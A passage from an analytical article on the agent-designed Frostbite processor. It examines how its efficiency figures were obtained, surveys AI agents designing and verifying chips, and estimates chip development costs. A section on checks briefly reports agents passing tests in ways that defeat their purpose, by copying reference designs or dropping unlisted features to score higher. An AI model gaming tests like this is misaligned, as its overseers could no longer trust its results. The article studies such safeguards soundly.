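|---|---|---|
| Independent pieces | Matrix multiplication, ChaCha20 encryption, sparse matrix–vector multiplication | 2D convolution, radix sort, principal component analysis* |
| Rounds of parallel work | Fast Fourier transform, a binomial calculation | Longest common subsequence, breadth-first search, k-means clustering, LU solve*, finite element analysis* |
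| Sequential chains | Biquad filter, SHA-256 | Huffman coding, Kalman filter* |
| Data-dependent branches | JSON processing | Random forest, LZ4 decompression* |
| Recursion | Merge sort, n-queens | Quicksort, k-d tree, Fibonacci |

The company calls all 25 programs "initially chosen" in its summary, but says in the same post that it added five to the held-out set later. These five are an especially strict test if the design was already final by then, but a weaker one if the company had already seen results for the other 20 and could choose among several candidates. Separate averages for the original ten held-out programs and the five additions would show whether the late choices raised the result.

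Many of the held-out programs closely resemble programs in the tuning set. Merge sort and quicksort both split a list and sort the parts, and software often computes a convolution as a matrix multiplication. The held-out results therefore show how well the design performs on new programs of familiar kinds. They are less informative about a web browser or a database, which combine all five patterns in millions of lines of code.

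### How the average comes about

The headline figure is a geometric mean over all 25 programs. Faisal and TechSpot both give the results for the two sets:

| Programs | Number | Performance per watt, relative to the reference core |
|---|---|---|
| Used for tuning | 10 | 6.02 |
| Held out | 15 | 3.83 |
| All | 25 | 4.59 |

The three figures are consistent, since the two sets combine to

(6.02¹⁰ × 3.83¹⁵)^(1/25) = 4.59

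TechSpot objects that the tuned programs pull up the overall average. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, also highlights the lower figure. The 3.83 figure is a better guide to how Frostbite would perform on a new program, because the agents could not adapt the design to the 15 programs it is based on.

The lead on the tuned programs is 57% larger than on the held-out programs. Tuning may account for much of this gap, but the two sets also contain different mixtures of work. Programs with many independent pieces, which suit a grid of tiles, make up 30% of the tuning set and 20% of the held-out set. The company could separate the two causes by repeating the project with the sets swapped. If tuning caused the gap, the lead would grow on the programs now held out and shrink on the others.

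Individual results differ far more than the two averages do. By the company's figures, they range from 1.15 for Fibonacci to 23.12 for 2D convolution, both in the held-out set. Without convolution, the overall mean falls to about 4.29 and the held-out mean to about 3.37. Without Fibonacci as well, the overall mean is 4.54, so the headline figure doesn't depend on one extreme result.

The held-out mean is still a rough estimate. If the 15 programs were a random sample of similar software, and the 13 between the two extremes all had the same ratio, a standard calculation on the logarithms of the ratios would give a 95% range of about 2.8 to 5.3 for the true average. The real range is wider because the 13 ratios can't all be equal.

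Convolution is close to an ideal case for Frostbite. It computes each point of an image from a small patch of neighbouring points, so each result needs little data and thousands can be computed independently. Fibonacci also has plenty of parallel work if the program uses the usual recursive method, in which each call makes two more, but each call does little more than one addition. A conventional core handles such calls with little overhead, while an interaction net has to create and remove nodes for each one, which probably explains why the gain is small despite the parallel work.

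The average also says little about the energy bill of a particular user. If a device spends half its energy on code like Fibonacci and half on code like convolution, switching to Frostbite would reduce its energy use to

0.5/1.15 + 0.5/23.12 = 0.456

of the old amount. That is an improvement of 2.2 times, whereas the geometric mean of the two ratios is 5.2. The Fibonacci half hardly shrinks, and it then accounts for nearly all the energy that remains.

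### The speed behind the ratios

PC Format and Faisal also report 8.77 times the performance per unit of area. The four-tile quad covers 0.792 square millimetres, and Faisal gives 0.895 for the reference core. If the efficiency and area figures come from the same runs and use these areas, they determine the relative speed and power:

- speed: 8.77 × 0.792/0.895 ≈ 7.8 times the reference core
- power: 7.8/4.59 ≈ 1.7 times the reference core

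Frostbite would then be more efficient because it finishes much sooner, even though it draws more power. The result would also counter the common suspicion that a design scores well on performance per watt only because it is slow.

But 7.8 is surprisingly large. Each tile, with its share of the cache, takes up 22% of the reference core's area but would have to do almost twice the core's work per second. Four of the 25 programs are sequential, so extra tiles can speed them up only a little. If those four ran only as fast as on the reference core, the other 21 would have to run about 11.5 times as fast on average.

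How plausible this is depends on the reference core's clock rate. At an assumed 0.8 instructions per cycle, a core running at 500 MHz, the clock rate of Frostbite's layout, completes 400 million instructions per second. For Frostbite to be 7.8 times as fast, each tile must do the equivalent of about 1.6 conventional instructions per cycle. That is hard for such a small unit, though special operations that do several steps at once could make it possible. If the core runs at 1.5 GHz instead, each tile must do the equivalent of about 4.7 per cycle, which would be remarkable even for a large out-of-order core.

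There are also less impressive explanations. The reference programs may have used the core badly, or the performance-per-area figure may cover different parts of the two designs. For example, a conventional core's area can include or leave out its larger caches. A table with the running time, power and area behind each ratio would settle this, and the company could publish one without new experiments.

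### A modest reference core

Architect Labs describes the reference as a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU". Faisal reports that it is a dual-issue, in-order core. The company's description is accurate, since dual-issue cores are superscalar and "silicon-proven" means that someone has already manufactured the core. But many readers will imagine something much larger. TechSpot compares the core to the small ones that handle light background tasks in phones. PC Format's headline describes Frostbite as almost five times as efficient as the products on the market, although the comparison was with only one small core.

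A small core may be hard to beat on efficiency, however. Phone makers run background tasks on small cores because these cores use little energy. A server core uses extra power for its out-of-order circuitry, so Frostbite's lead in performance per watt could be larger against a server core.

Fu and colleagues' comparison of three RISC-V cores suggests how a stronger reference would change Frostbite's results. Their out-of-order core completed 63% more instructions per cycle than their dual-issue core and was 65% larger. If the same ratios held here at an equal clock rate, Frostbite's speed advantage would fall from 7.8 to about 4.8, but its advantage in performance per area would hardly change. Its efficiency advantage could rise or fall, depending on the target clock rate. Adding an out-of-order core to Frostbite's comparison would test this guess.

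The missing name is a more serious problem. Two dual-issue cores can differ greatly in their caches, their branch prediction and how carefully they were laid out, so outsiders can't tell whether this one is a good example of its type. The company cites legal reasons for withholding the name. This is believable because licences for commercial cores and design tools often restrict the publication of test results, as they did with the commercial placement tools in Google's experiments.

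Architect Labs did name the product it compared Redwood with, the Jetson Orin Nano. R&D World reports that Nvidia has announced a successor for the first half of 2027, with twice the AI performance of the Orin Nano Super. Readers can therefore allow for newer Nvidia hardware when judging Redwood, but they can't make a similar adjustment for Frostbite.

The company could keep its unnamed core and add a public one. OpenHW Group's *CV32A65X DESIGN DOCUMENT* describes a version of CVA6, an open six-stage RISC-V core that starts one instruction at a time. The dual-issue core that Fu and colleagues tested is an extended CVA6. Anyone can get the source code for these designs, so another team could put one through the same 7-nanometre process and check the result.

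A commercial core in a chip that people can buy would be useful in a different way, because its speed and power can be measured directly. Chips and Cheese's *Inside SiFive’s P550 Microarchitecture* tests an out-of-order core that can handle three instructions per cycle, in a chip running at 1.4 GHz. The chip uses a 12-nanometre process, so a comparison with a 7-nanometre Frostbite would have to allow for the older transistors. According to the article, the core's performance also depends heavily on how a chipmaker implements it, so the comparison would have to specify the clock rate and caches as well as the core's name.

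### Four tiles against one core

Comparing four tiles with a single core is fair because the quad is 12% smaller than the core. Chip buyers pay for area and electricity, regardless of the number of units inside.

Adding more reference cores to the comparison would also do little to change either of Frostbite's ratios. Four copies of the core could run a parallel program up to four times as fast, but they would draw about four times the power and occupy four times the area.

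Extra cores do improve performance per watt if the designer uses them to lower the voltage. Two cores at half the clock rate can match one core at the full rate on a parallel program, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. A 20% lower voltage cuts switching energy to 64% of its original value (0.8²). If the reference core could be run this way, and leakage and the overhead of sharing the work stayed small, its performance per watt would rise by a factor of 1.56. Frostbite's lead would then drop from 4.59-fold to 2.9-fold.

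Frostbite already gains efficiency by running several tiles at a low clock rate. This is a real benefit of parallel design, but conventional multicore chips can have it too. The fairest test would give several conventional cores the same chip area, tune them for the parallel programs, and compare energy use at equal speed. The comparison should cover a range of speeds, because either design may have been measured at an inefficient setting.

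### Small problems

The company shrank its Fourier transform, radix sort and LU programs to one sixty-fourth of their size in SPLASH-2, a standard set of parallel test programs from the 1990s. It says the regular sizes were unsuitable for exploratory work. Agents that try many designs need quick results, and at 10,000 cycles per second, simulating one second of work on a 500 MHz chip takes about 14 hours.

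Shrinking a problem can change which memory it uses. SPLASH-2's usual Fourier transform has 65,536 points of 16 bytes each, which take up 1 megabyte. A sixty-fourth of that is 16 kilobytes. The usual LU problem is a 512 × 512 matrix, which takes up 2 megabytes. Reduced by the same factor, it would be 64 × 64 and take up 32 kilobytes. Data this small can stay close to the arithmetic units, where Frostbite should do best.

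Shrinking the problems doesn't automatically favour Frostbite, because the small versions also help the reference core, whose nearest cache probably holds about 32 kilobytes. But they don't test what happens when the data no longer fits nearby, which is where the two designs may differ most. A conventional core can then fetch a long row of numbers in large blocks, which is harder with a net's scattered nodes. The same problem may also fill Frostbite's memories sooner, because each node needs space for its connections as well as its values.

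The company could run each program at several sizes, from 16 kilobytes to many megabytes, and plot the ratio against the size. A steady ratio would resolve the objection, but if the ratio fell sharply once the data no longer fit in the tiles' own memories, the 4.59 figure would apply only to small problems. The power figures for the larger runs should include main memory, because moving data to and from it can use more energy than the arithmetic.

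These larger runs don't have to slow down the design search, because developers need them only for the final evaluation. An FPGA version of Frostbite would also complete them much faster than a simulator.

### The software on each side

Comparing the performance of two processors with different instruction sets also compares their compilers. Frostbite's agents worked on both its compiler and its hardware, so they could change how a tuning program was compiled into a net and how the tiles ran it. The 4.59-fold figure therefore includes any gain from better compilation. The reference core was already finished, but a fair comparison requires similar care with its software.

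Vector instructions show how much this can matter. Many conventional cores, including small ones in phones, can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. If the reference core has such instructions but its programs didn't use them, the numerical programs ran far below the core's ability. Suppose that using them would triple its performance per watt on eight of the 25 programs. The overall figure would then fall to

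4.59 / 3^(8/25) = 3.2

without any change to either processor.

Frostbite's software may also have held it back. Compilers for conventional cores have had decades of work, while Vine is a young language with a small team, so a better Vine compiler could later raise the ratio. For now, it would be useful to publish both versions of every program with the compiler settings and invite specialists to improve either version.

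The results also lack a score from SPEC's standard suite, which would let readers compare Frostbite with hundreds of familiar processors. This omission is reasonable in a first announcement because SPEC's programs are large applications written in conventional languages. Someone would have to rewrite them in Vine or build a new compiler, and the programs run for far too long to simulate in full.

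Smaller public suites such as Embench and CoreMark would be a practical first step, because their programs are short enough to translate and people outside the company chose them. A good result on these suites would reduce the suspicion that the 25 programs suit Frostbite unusually well, although choices made in rewriting a program in Vine could still favour one side.

### Clock rate and power estimates

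Frostbite's clock rate fell from 800 MHz to 500 MHz in layout, so its performance figures depend on which rate was used. If the performance per area came from the 800 MHz estimate, using 500 MHz would lower it from 8.77 to 5.5. The implied speed would fall from 7.8 to 4.9 times that of the reference core.

Performance per watt is less sensitive to the clock, provided that speed and power are measured at the same frequency, because a lower clock raises only the leakage energy per task. Each task takes 1.6 times as long at 500 MHz, so if leakage made up 20% of the energy at 800 MHz, the energy per task would rise by 12% and the ratio would fall from 4.59 to 4.1. The error would be much larger if the two stages were mixed, since dividing the speed at 800 MHz by the power at 500 MHz would turn a true ratio of 2.9 into 4.59.

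As TechSpot points out, all the power figures come from models. Some modelling errors cancel out when both designs go through the same process with the same tools. If the library overstates every gate's efficiency by 10%, for example, the ratio barely changes. Errors that affect only Frostbite don't cancel. If its real power were 30% higher than estimated, the overall figure would be 3.5 and the held-out figure 2.9. The overall lead would disappear only if Frostbite's real power were 4.59 times the estimate, a far larger error than one would expect from a careful calculation on a finished layout.

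The company has also published a breakdown of Frostbite's energy use, which PC Format reproduces. Comparing it with the same breakdown for the reference core would show whether the saving comes from memory, control circuits or arithmetic. This would help check both the total saving and the company's explanation for it. If the company is right about small local memories, most of the saving should come from memory.

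Measurements from a manufactured chip would replace the estimates. According to Faisal, the company says that matching its figures against silicon would take several tape-outs. Even a single test chip with one quad and an open conventional core would help a great deal, because both would come from the same wafer and an outside laboratory could measure them with the same instruments.

### Architecture or comparison?

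None of these objections is likely to account for the whole gain by itself, but several moderate ones together could account for most of it. Take the held-out figure of 3.83. If better software improved the reference core by a factor of 1.42, as in the vector example, a lower voltage improved it by 1.56, and Frostbite used 30% more power than estimated, the lead would shrink to

3.83 / (1.42 × 1.56 × 1.3) = 1.3

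These corrections are hypothetical, and others could favour Frostbite. Still, the calculation shows why the architecture's advantage could be much smaller than a lead of almost four times in one comparison suggests.

A more direct experiment would replace only the four tiles in Frostbite's quad with four very small conventional cores of the same total area. It would keep the local memories, the shared cache and the ability to power down when idle, and run parallel versions of the same programs with work stealing in software. If the conventional quad came within 20% or so of Frostbite's efficiency, most of the gain would come from small parallel units and nearby memory, which designers can use without a new instruction set. If Frostbite were still three times as efficient, interaction nets would be the most likely reason.

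## How much of a processor agents can design and check without people

Architect Labs makes a claim about labour as well as efficiency, but outsiders can't tell how much help Frostbite's agents had. Other groups have published the exact instructions they gave their chip-designing agents, and some have also published the agents' mistakes, the costs and the hours people spent.

### From 219 words to a core

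Krishna and colleagues at Verkor published the full requirements document for VerCore. It specified a RISC-V core with multiplication but no division, and a five-stage, in-order pipeline that starts one instruction at a time. It set a clock target of 1.6 GHz and a maximum average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. It also set the goal of scoring as high as possible on CoreMark, a small standard benchmark. People had already chosen the instruction set and the basic microarchitecture. They also supplied the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, open-source layout tools and Spike, a widely used software model of a RISC-V processor.

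Verkor's agent system, Design Conductor, then worked for 12 hours without help. It wrote a design proposal, reviewed it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle, and wrote each module and a test for it. After assembling the core, it ran test programs on Spike and the simulated circuit and compared the register contents and memory accesses.

In one of these tests, the core's third register write went to the wrong register. The agent converted the simulator's recording of the core's signals into a table and wrote a Python script to search it. The core had jumped correctly but then executed an instruction from just after the jump, which the pipeline should have discarded. The agent traced the fault to the logic that discards such instructions.

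Once the core passed its tests, the agent read the timing reports from the layout tools and revised the RTL to raise the clock rate. It carried several versions through layout to see which was fastest. A taken branch wasted one clock cycle in some versions and two in others. Wasting only one requires fitting more logic into a single cycle, but the agent found that the core could still run fast enough.

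In ASAP7, the academic 7-nanometre kit, the best version reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target. Its CoreMark score was 3,261, or about 2.2 per megahertz. Without caches, it covers 2,809 square micrometres. About 280 copies would fit in the area of one Frostbite quad, which includes caches.

The limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction was essential. Without it, the agent sometimes produced a core that handled branches much worse, even though the document already asked for the best CoreMark score. A processor's speed is its clock rate divided by its average cycles per instruction, so an agent that concentrated on the clock target could easily end up with a slower core. A core that ran at 1.6 GHz but needed 2 cycles per instruction would complete 800 million instructions per second, whereas one at 1.48 GHz and 1.5 cycles would complete 987 million. With the limit in place, the agent added a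 cycle counter to its test set-up and divided the count by the number of instructions in Spike's record, so it could check every version against the limit.

The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would probably have avoided. Its first attempts at *forwarding*, which passes a result to a later instruction before the core has stored it, often put too much logic into one cycle. When one version missed its clock target, the agent started deepening the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It sometimes read its RTL as if it were ordinary software, and once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. The agent eventually corrected these errors using the timing reports, but each one wasted time and tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes).

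### Cheaper cores and larger designs

Krishna and colleagues haven't published VerCore's cost. They say Design Conductor has to keep making progress over "many tens of billions of tokens", and that they stopped the VerCore run after it had used a certain number of tokens.

Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* showed that one person can get a similar result for very little money. Hsu used publicly available Claude models through a $200-a-month consumer subscription and wrote only a specification of 50 to 100 lines for each run. The agent first designed a core that completes each instruction in a single long cycle, then a five-stage pipeline. It laid out both for an older 130-nanometre process and moved the pipeline to ASAP7 without changing its RTL. The pipeline reached 1.50 GHz on ASAP7 at the first attempt, and a further run estimated its limit at 1.55 GHz. The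 four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total, and their tokens would have cost $9.80 at Anthropic's normal prices.

The true cost was probably somewhat higher. Hsu's log records about 2,500 tokens of output for the run that wrote the 742-line pipeline, but that much Verilog (the language of the RTL) would normally take several thousand by itself. Even if the models had written 50 times as much as the log shows, the total would still be only about $19.

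Hsu's core was easier to design than VerCore because it has no multiplier. The agent could also start from the settings for a RISC-V example that comes with the layout tools. Many open-source RISC-V cores are on the internet, so the models had very likely seen similar designs in training. Critics raised the same objection to VerCore. The objection is reasonable for such a familiar kind of processor, though Krishna and colleagues call it "specious".

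The Verkor team's next project is better evidence of what an agent can design, because the team knew of no existing hardware that the agent could have copied. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses the data a language model stores about the text it has processed so far. The agent started from the TurboQuant paper, some software and a prompt of about a page, wrote its own specification and designed a circuit with 5,129 arithmetic units. The work took about 80 hours and used 12 times as many tokens as VerCore. The design met its 125 MHz target in a layout for a large FPGA.

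Checking VerTQ was harder than checking VerCore. A correct RISC-V core must match Spike exactly, but VerTQ rounds some numbers more coarsely than the Python software it was compared with. A small difference could therefore be harmless rounding or a real bug, and the agent had to trace each one to its cause. One was a bug in the unit that computes exponentials, whose formula was too inaccurate for some inputs, so the agent replaced the formula with a more precise one. With few servers available, the agent could test all 36 layers of a real language model on only 64 tokens of text, although the team considers 32,000 a useful length for larger tests.

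### Agents as architects

VerCore's designers were told what kind of pipeline to build, whereas Frostbite's had to choose an architecture. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make such choices. Its 20 tasks range from choosing what a cache should discard to scheduling data transfers between AI chips. It scores each design by its simulated performance relative to a standard or published design.

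Every agent did each task under three conditions. In one, it had a ready-made test loop and could measure one design after another. In another, it had the simulator's source code but had to set up its own experiments, and its first valid official result was final. In the hardest, it had no simulator and had to choose a design using only a description of the workload and its own calculations.

The table gives the geometric mean of the scores, where 1 equals the baseline, and the share of tasks in which the agent beat the baseline.

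| Agent's model | Ready-made test loop | Simulator code | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 (85%) | 1.88 (95%) | 1.21 (65%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 (85%) | 1.90 (85%) | 0.61 (25%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 (85%) | 1.32 (60%) | 0.72 (35%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (60%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.45 (30%) |

Measurements let an agent recover from a bad idea. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to speed up an operation in which eight chips arranged in a ring add up their data. It tried a method with fewer steps, but this took 64,772 cycles, about four times as long as the baseline, because the data had to travel further around the ring. The agent then went back to the original method, split the data into smaller pieces and cut the time to 10,188 cycles, 35% less than the baseline.

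GPT-5.5 did slightly better still when it had to build its own experiments, largely because of one task. When designing an accelerator that computes inside its memory, it wrote a script to try many settings and found a design 18.75 times as good as the baseline. With the ready-made loop, it had only matched the baseline. If all its designs were valid, its averages without this task are 1.79 with the loop and 1.67 with the simulator code. The weaker agents often submitted a design without running the simulator. Gemma ran it before its first submission in only 30% of the tasks.

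Without a simulator, the agents could still produce working designs, but they were poor at judging whether a design was good. Of 80 submissions, 56 ran and met all the requirements. Of those, 31 were worse than the baseline, including 19 that the agent had predicted would be better. GPT-5.5 predicted that one memory controller would deliver 8% more data per second than the baseline, but it delivered 13% less. Half of this model's performance predictions were off by 93% or more, and only 15% of the results fell within the range it had predicted.

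Frostbite's first proposal had the same weakness. ArchEval's results suggest that the quality of the final design depended mainly on the fast chip model the agents used afterwards. However, Wang and colleagues ran each combination of agent, task and condition only once, and much stronger AI models have come out since.

### OpenAI's tests on two small cores

OpenAI tested some of those newer models, among others, on rewriting small RISC-V cores and designing new ones. The two existing cores were PicoRV32 and Ibex, and OpenAI collected 9,881 scored runs with different models and token budgets. In the rewriting tasks, the model had to make the existing core do more work per second.

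凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score for improving both cores when each run used about 112,000 tokens. On PicoRV32, its average was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, which is only slightly older. ArchEval's results for GPT-5.5 may therefore be a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026.

All five models scored higher on new cores than on rewritten ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's new cores averaged over 0.7 for PicoRV32 and about 0.75 for Ibex. The scores are normalised, so 0.75 doesn't mean that three-quarters of the cores worked.

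A model could leave some features out of a new core, including performance counters, which programmers use to find out why their software is slow, and some of the original core's extra instructions. Removing hardware can shorten the slowest signal path and allow a faster clock. A core without the counters could therefore win the test and still be useless to a customer who needs them. OpenAI wants future tests to have stricter feature lists, limits on area, and timing checks after layout.

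### What each kind of check misses

Design Conductor and similar systems depend on automatic checks because people can't read RTL as fast as agents write it. The main checks differ in how they handle mistakes, such as an agent using Arm's rule for division by zero in a RISC-V core. RISC-V requires the result to be a number whose bits are all 1, while on Arm the result is 0.

*Simulation* finds the error only if a test divides by zero. With random 32-bit numbers, each test has a one in 4.3 billion chance of doing so, and a billion tests have only a 21% chance of including a zero divisor. Engineers therefore add tests for special cases, but they have to think of those cases first. Design Conductor 2.0 ran 918,000 tests, including special cases, on a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers. That covers about one in 20 trillion possible input pairs.

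*Comparison with a reference model* removes the need to work out the correct results by hand. Spike would return the right answer for division by zero, so the mismatch would show up as soon as a test program performed that division. But a reference written by the same agent could follow the Arm rule too.

Hsu checked only the single-cycle core against Spike, by comparing how many instructions each executed in 40 standard test programs. The pipelined cores then had to execute the same sequence of instruction addresses as the single-cycle core. A wrong sum doesn't change that sequence unless the program later branches on it. The test programs branch to an error routine when they detect a wrong result, which makes the method much stronger, but only for the cases those programs test.

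*Equivalence checking* between the RTL and the gates would catch any change the synthesis tool made to the core's behaviour, but it would miss the division error, because both versions would return 0. Hsu simulated the finished gates on the same 40 programs instead of running an equivalence check.

*Formal proof* can show that a circuit obeys a written rule for every input. If a circuit mistakenly follows Arm's rule, a proof against the correct RISC-V rule fails and reveals the error without anyone having to think of a test. But if whoever wrote the rule also had Arm in mind, the proof succeeds and the chip is still wrong. A proof also covers only the rules someone has written down, so even a perfect proof of the division unit would not have found VerCore's jump error.

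All four methods can also pass a core that gives correct answers too slowly. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes an example from an out-of-order core built by agents. A new branch predictor reduced the cycle count over 10 repetitions of CoreMark but increased it by 9.98% over 8,000. The slowdown began at repetition 238, when another predictor, which decides when a load from memory should wait for earlier writes, started making one load wait unnecessarily every time. Because the load always waited, the predictor never received the evidence that would have corrected it.

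The agents discovered this because they could run the core on an FPGA. For the finished core, preparing the FPGA and running the long test took 24.5 minutes, compared with almost four hours in simulation. An agent with only the short test would have kept the slower design.

Long tests also help check whether a design is correct. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents add features to BOOM, an existing out-of-order RISC-V core, and then ran an older SPEC suite in full, more than 25 trillion instructions. At 10,000 instructions per second, a typical speed for a detailed simulation, this would take about 79 years, so tests this long need FPGAs. They cover far more situations than CoreMark does, but only those that arise in the chosen programs.

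Agents may also pass a test in a way that defeats its purpose. If an agent has to write a faster version of a circuit and can find the original on the same computer, it may copy the original. CHIA therefore runs agents in isolated software environments, away from reference designs and the manufacturers' confidential files. ArchEval keeps its scoring programs where agents can't edit them. Isolation doesn't prevent the kind of shortcut seen in OpenAI's tests, because a model that leaves out an unlisted feature hasn't broken any rule.

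Human teams use all these checks too and still miss errors. In the 2024 edition of an industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, down from 24% two years earlier and the lowest share in the survey's roughly 20-year history. Some of the failures came from analogue circuits or power problems rather than faulty logic. Even so, a finished layout like VerCore's or Frostbite's may still not produce a working chip.

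### One person and a proof checker

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) tested how far proof could replace human review. Over five weeks, Hickey directed five long-running AI agents through consumer subscriptions. The agents produced a compiler, a small multitasking system and a chip design with a RISC-V core and a switching network. Hickey didn't write any of the RTL or read any of the proofs. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted or rejected each proof.

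For some circuits, the agents proved in Lean that the design met its specification, and equivalence checks then linked that design to the Verilog and the finished gates. Only these circuits, which make up 13% of the logic cells in the final layout, have this level of assurance. Agents wrote the RTL for another 62%, including the RISC-V core, and layout tools added the rest.

Hickey also kept a record of errors. In two weeks of July, Lean and the agents' checks on each other caught 255 mistakes in the project's mathematical work, such as outdated citations and claims that went beyond the evidence. No incorrect proof got into the record, because Lean would have rejected it, so most of the recorded mistakes were in what the agents were trying to prove or what they said about it.

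Lean can't check whether a specification describes what the person wants. Hickey's method starts to address this before the design work. The person writes down the goal in ordinary language, agents look for gaps and contradictions, and an interview settles the open points. The person also fixes the criteria for success in advance, so nobody can adjust them to suit the result. After the proof, the agents restate what they have proved in simpler terms. Lean checks that the simpler version follows from the full one, but a person still has to read it.

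The design went to a shared manufacturing run for small chips, and delivery is expected in May 2027. Until then, the project is evidence that one person can get a partly proved design to tape-out, but not that the chip works. The project also took substantial human effort. During a measured period of almost five days near the end, Hickey was engaged for about 37 hours, or 7.7 hours a day. Hickey has worked on switching chips and formal proof, on and off, since the 1980s, so the result is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

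### Where people still step in

According to Itoh and Kadomoto's record of the project, people set the goal for each stage, suggested large steps such as out-of-order execution, approved work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, coding, testing and debugging. For three late improvements, the record shows 11 messages from people, compared with 29 versions of the RTL and 115 simulations by the agents.

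The agents' finished core starts up to three instructions per cycle and scores 5.61 CoreMark per megahertz, 12% more than the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source core designed by people. The comparison is rough because the memories and compiler settings differed, and the agents' core uses more than twice as much FPGA logic. Still, the core is a large improvement on VerCore, and people made few of the detailed decisions.

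People have to give more detail when a new circuit must fit into an existing one. A page of instructions was enough for VerTQ. When Verkor's team asked the same system to add a function to an existing network switch, the team specified the packet format, the counters, how to share the adders and which traffic should have priority. The agent could work out how to build each part, but it couldn't choose the packet format freely because other equipment has to understand the packets.

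Krishna and colleagues found that human review was now the main bottleneck. Their best remedy was to set the main limits on power, speed and area at the start. When the agent set such goals itself, they were sometimes too ambitious, such as too high a clock rate. It also proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to the layout settings would have solved the problem.

Agents can reliably build a small processor of a familiar kind if they have a precise specification, a trustworthy reference and measurements to learn from. They can also build a fairly advanced out-of-order core if people set the direction. They are less dependable at judging a design before they can measure it, and they may not notice that a requirement is missing.

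This makes it believable that agents wrote Frostbite's RTL and took it to layout by themselves. Checking it was harder than checking VerCore, because a new instruction set has no established reference like Spike. Developers can compare the final answers of Frostbite's programs with those from an ordinary computer, but that tests only the situations that arise in those programs. An independent team could write its own model of the instruction set from the specification, then run new programs on both the model and Frostbite's design. Any disagreement would point to a bug in one of them or to a passage in the specification that the two teams read differently.

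## Whether cheaper design makes new processors usable

Agents may design processors far more cheaply than engineers can, but nobody can use a new processor until someone manufactures it and supplies software for it. TechSpot points out that existing x86 and Arm programs won't run on Frostbite. Architect Labs expects cheaper design to bring new architectures to every class of chip. Whether that happens depends on how much of a new processor's cost is design, and on who pays for the rest.

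### What a new chip costs

The consultancy IBS, which doesn't sell chips or design tools, estimated that developing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip would cost $725 million. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* attributes about $314 million of this to software and $154 million to verification. The remaining $257 million would cover everything else, including architecture, layout, licensed blocks and prototypes.

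Such estimates have often been too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compares IBS figures from 2014 and 2018, in which the cost of a 16- or 14-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million to $106 million. A similar discount would cut the 2018 figure for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million to about $280 million. When Marvell bought the network-chip maker Innovium in 2021, Innovium had raised $402 million, still had $145 million in cash, and was on its third generation of chips. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Reuters put the design cost of OpenAI's first chip at $500 million, and according to TechRound, software and supporting systems could double that.

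Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) explain in *The EDA Primer* that companies typically write just 20–30% of a large chip's RTL specially for it. They reuse or license the rest, such as the memory and USB controllers, because a ready-made block costs a fraction of what a dedicated team would. Agents could change this by writing more of these blocks themselves, though a licensed block has the advantage of already working in other chips.

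Agents can't lower the price of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. A leading-edge chip needs more than 60 of them, according to SemiAnalysis, and Wong and colleagues put the price of a set in the tens of millions of dollars. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, so companies usually have to buy new masks at least once. They then pay for every wafer, as well as for packaging and testing. Tom's Hardware reports that IBS expected a 2-nanometre wafer to cost about $30,000, compared with $20,000 at 3 nanometres.

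### If design labour became 90% cheaper

Suppose that $100 million of IBS's total goes to tools, licensed blocks, masks and prototypes, and that the rest, apart from software, is labour for design and verification.

| Cost | Now | With design labour 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, circuit design and layout | $157 million | $16 million |
| Verification | $154 million | $15 million |
| Tools, licensed blocks, masks and prototypes | $100 million | $100 million |
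| Software | $314 million | $314 million |
| Total | $725 million | $445 million |

The total falls by 39%, and software's share rises from 43% to 71%. These percentages would stay the same if IBS overestimated every item by the same factor. The real saving would probably be smaller, because part of the verification budget pays for computers and agents also need computing power. An executive quoted by Semiconductor Engineering says chip companies' spending is already shifting from people to computing, since AI makes it easy to try many more designs.

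The effect on the price of a chip depends on how many the company sells. If a $30,000 wafer yields 60 good chips, each costs $500 to manufacture, before packaging and testing. Adding an equal share of the development cost gives:

| Chips sold | Cost per chip now | With cheaper design labour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $7,750 | $4,950 | 36% |
| 1 million | $1,225 | $945 | 23% |
| 10 million | $573 | $545 | 5% |

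Cheaper design therefore helps most with chips that sell in small numbers, the kind Architect Labs wants to make possible. But if agents also made the software 90% cheaper, a chip that sells 100,000 copies would cost about $2,125, or 73% less than now. For such chips, software costs matter about as much as design costs.

Frostbite would need a smaller budget than this because it uses an older 7-nanometre process. Based on Semiconductor Engineering's discount, a 7-nanometre chip costs about $160 million. A small test chip can also share a manufacturing run with other projects, as Hickey's did.

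Development time would shrink more than cost. Wong and colleagues say manufacturing takes three to four months, while Reuters gives about six months for a normal tape-out, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. If design takes 24 months and a company needs two tape-outs of six months each, it waits three years for a chip it can sell. Cutting design time by 90% would reduce the wait to 14.4 months, of which 12 are manufacturing.

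### Old software on new processors

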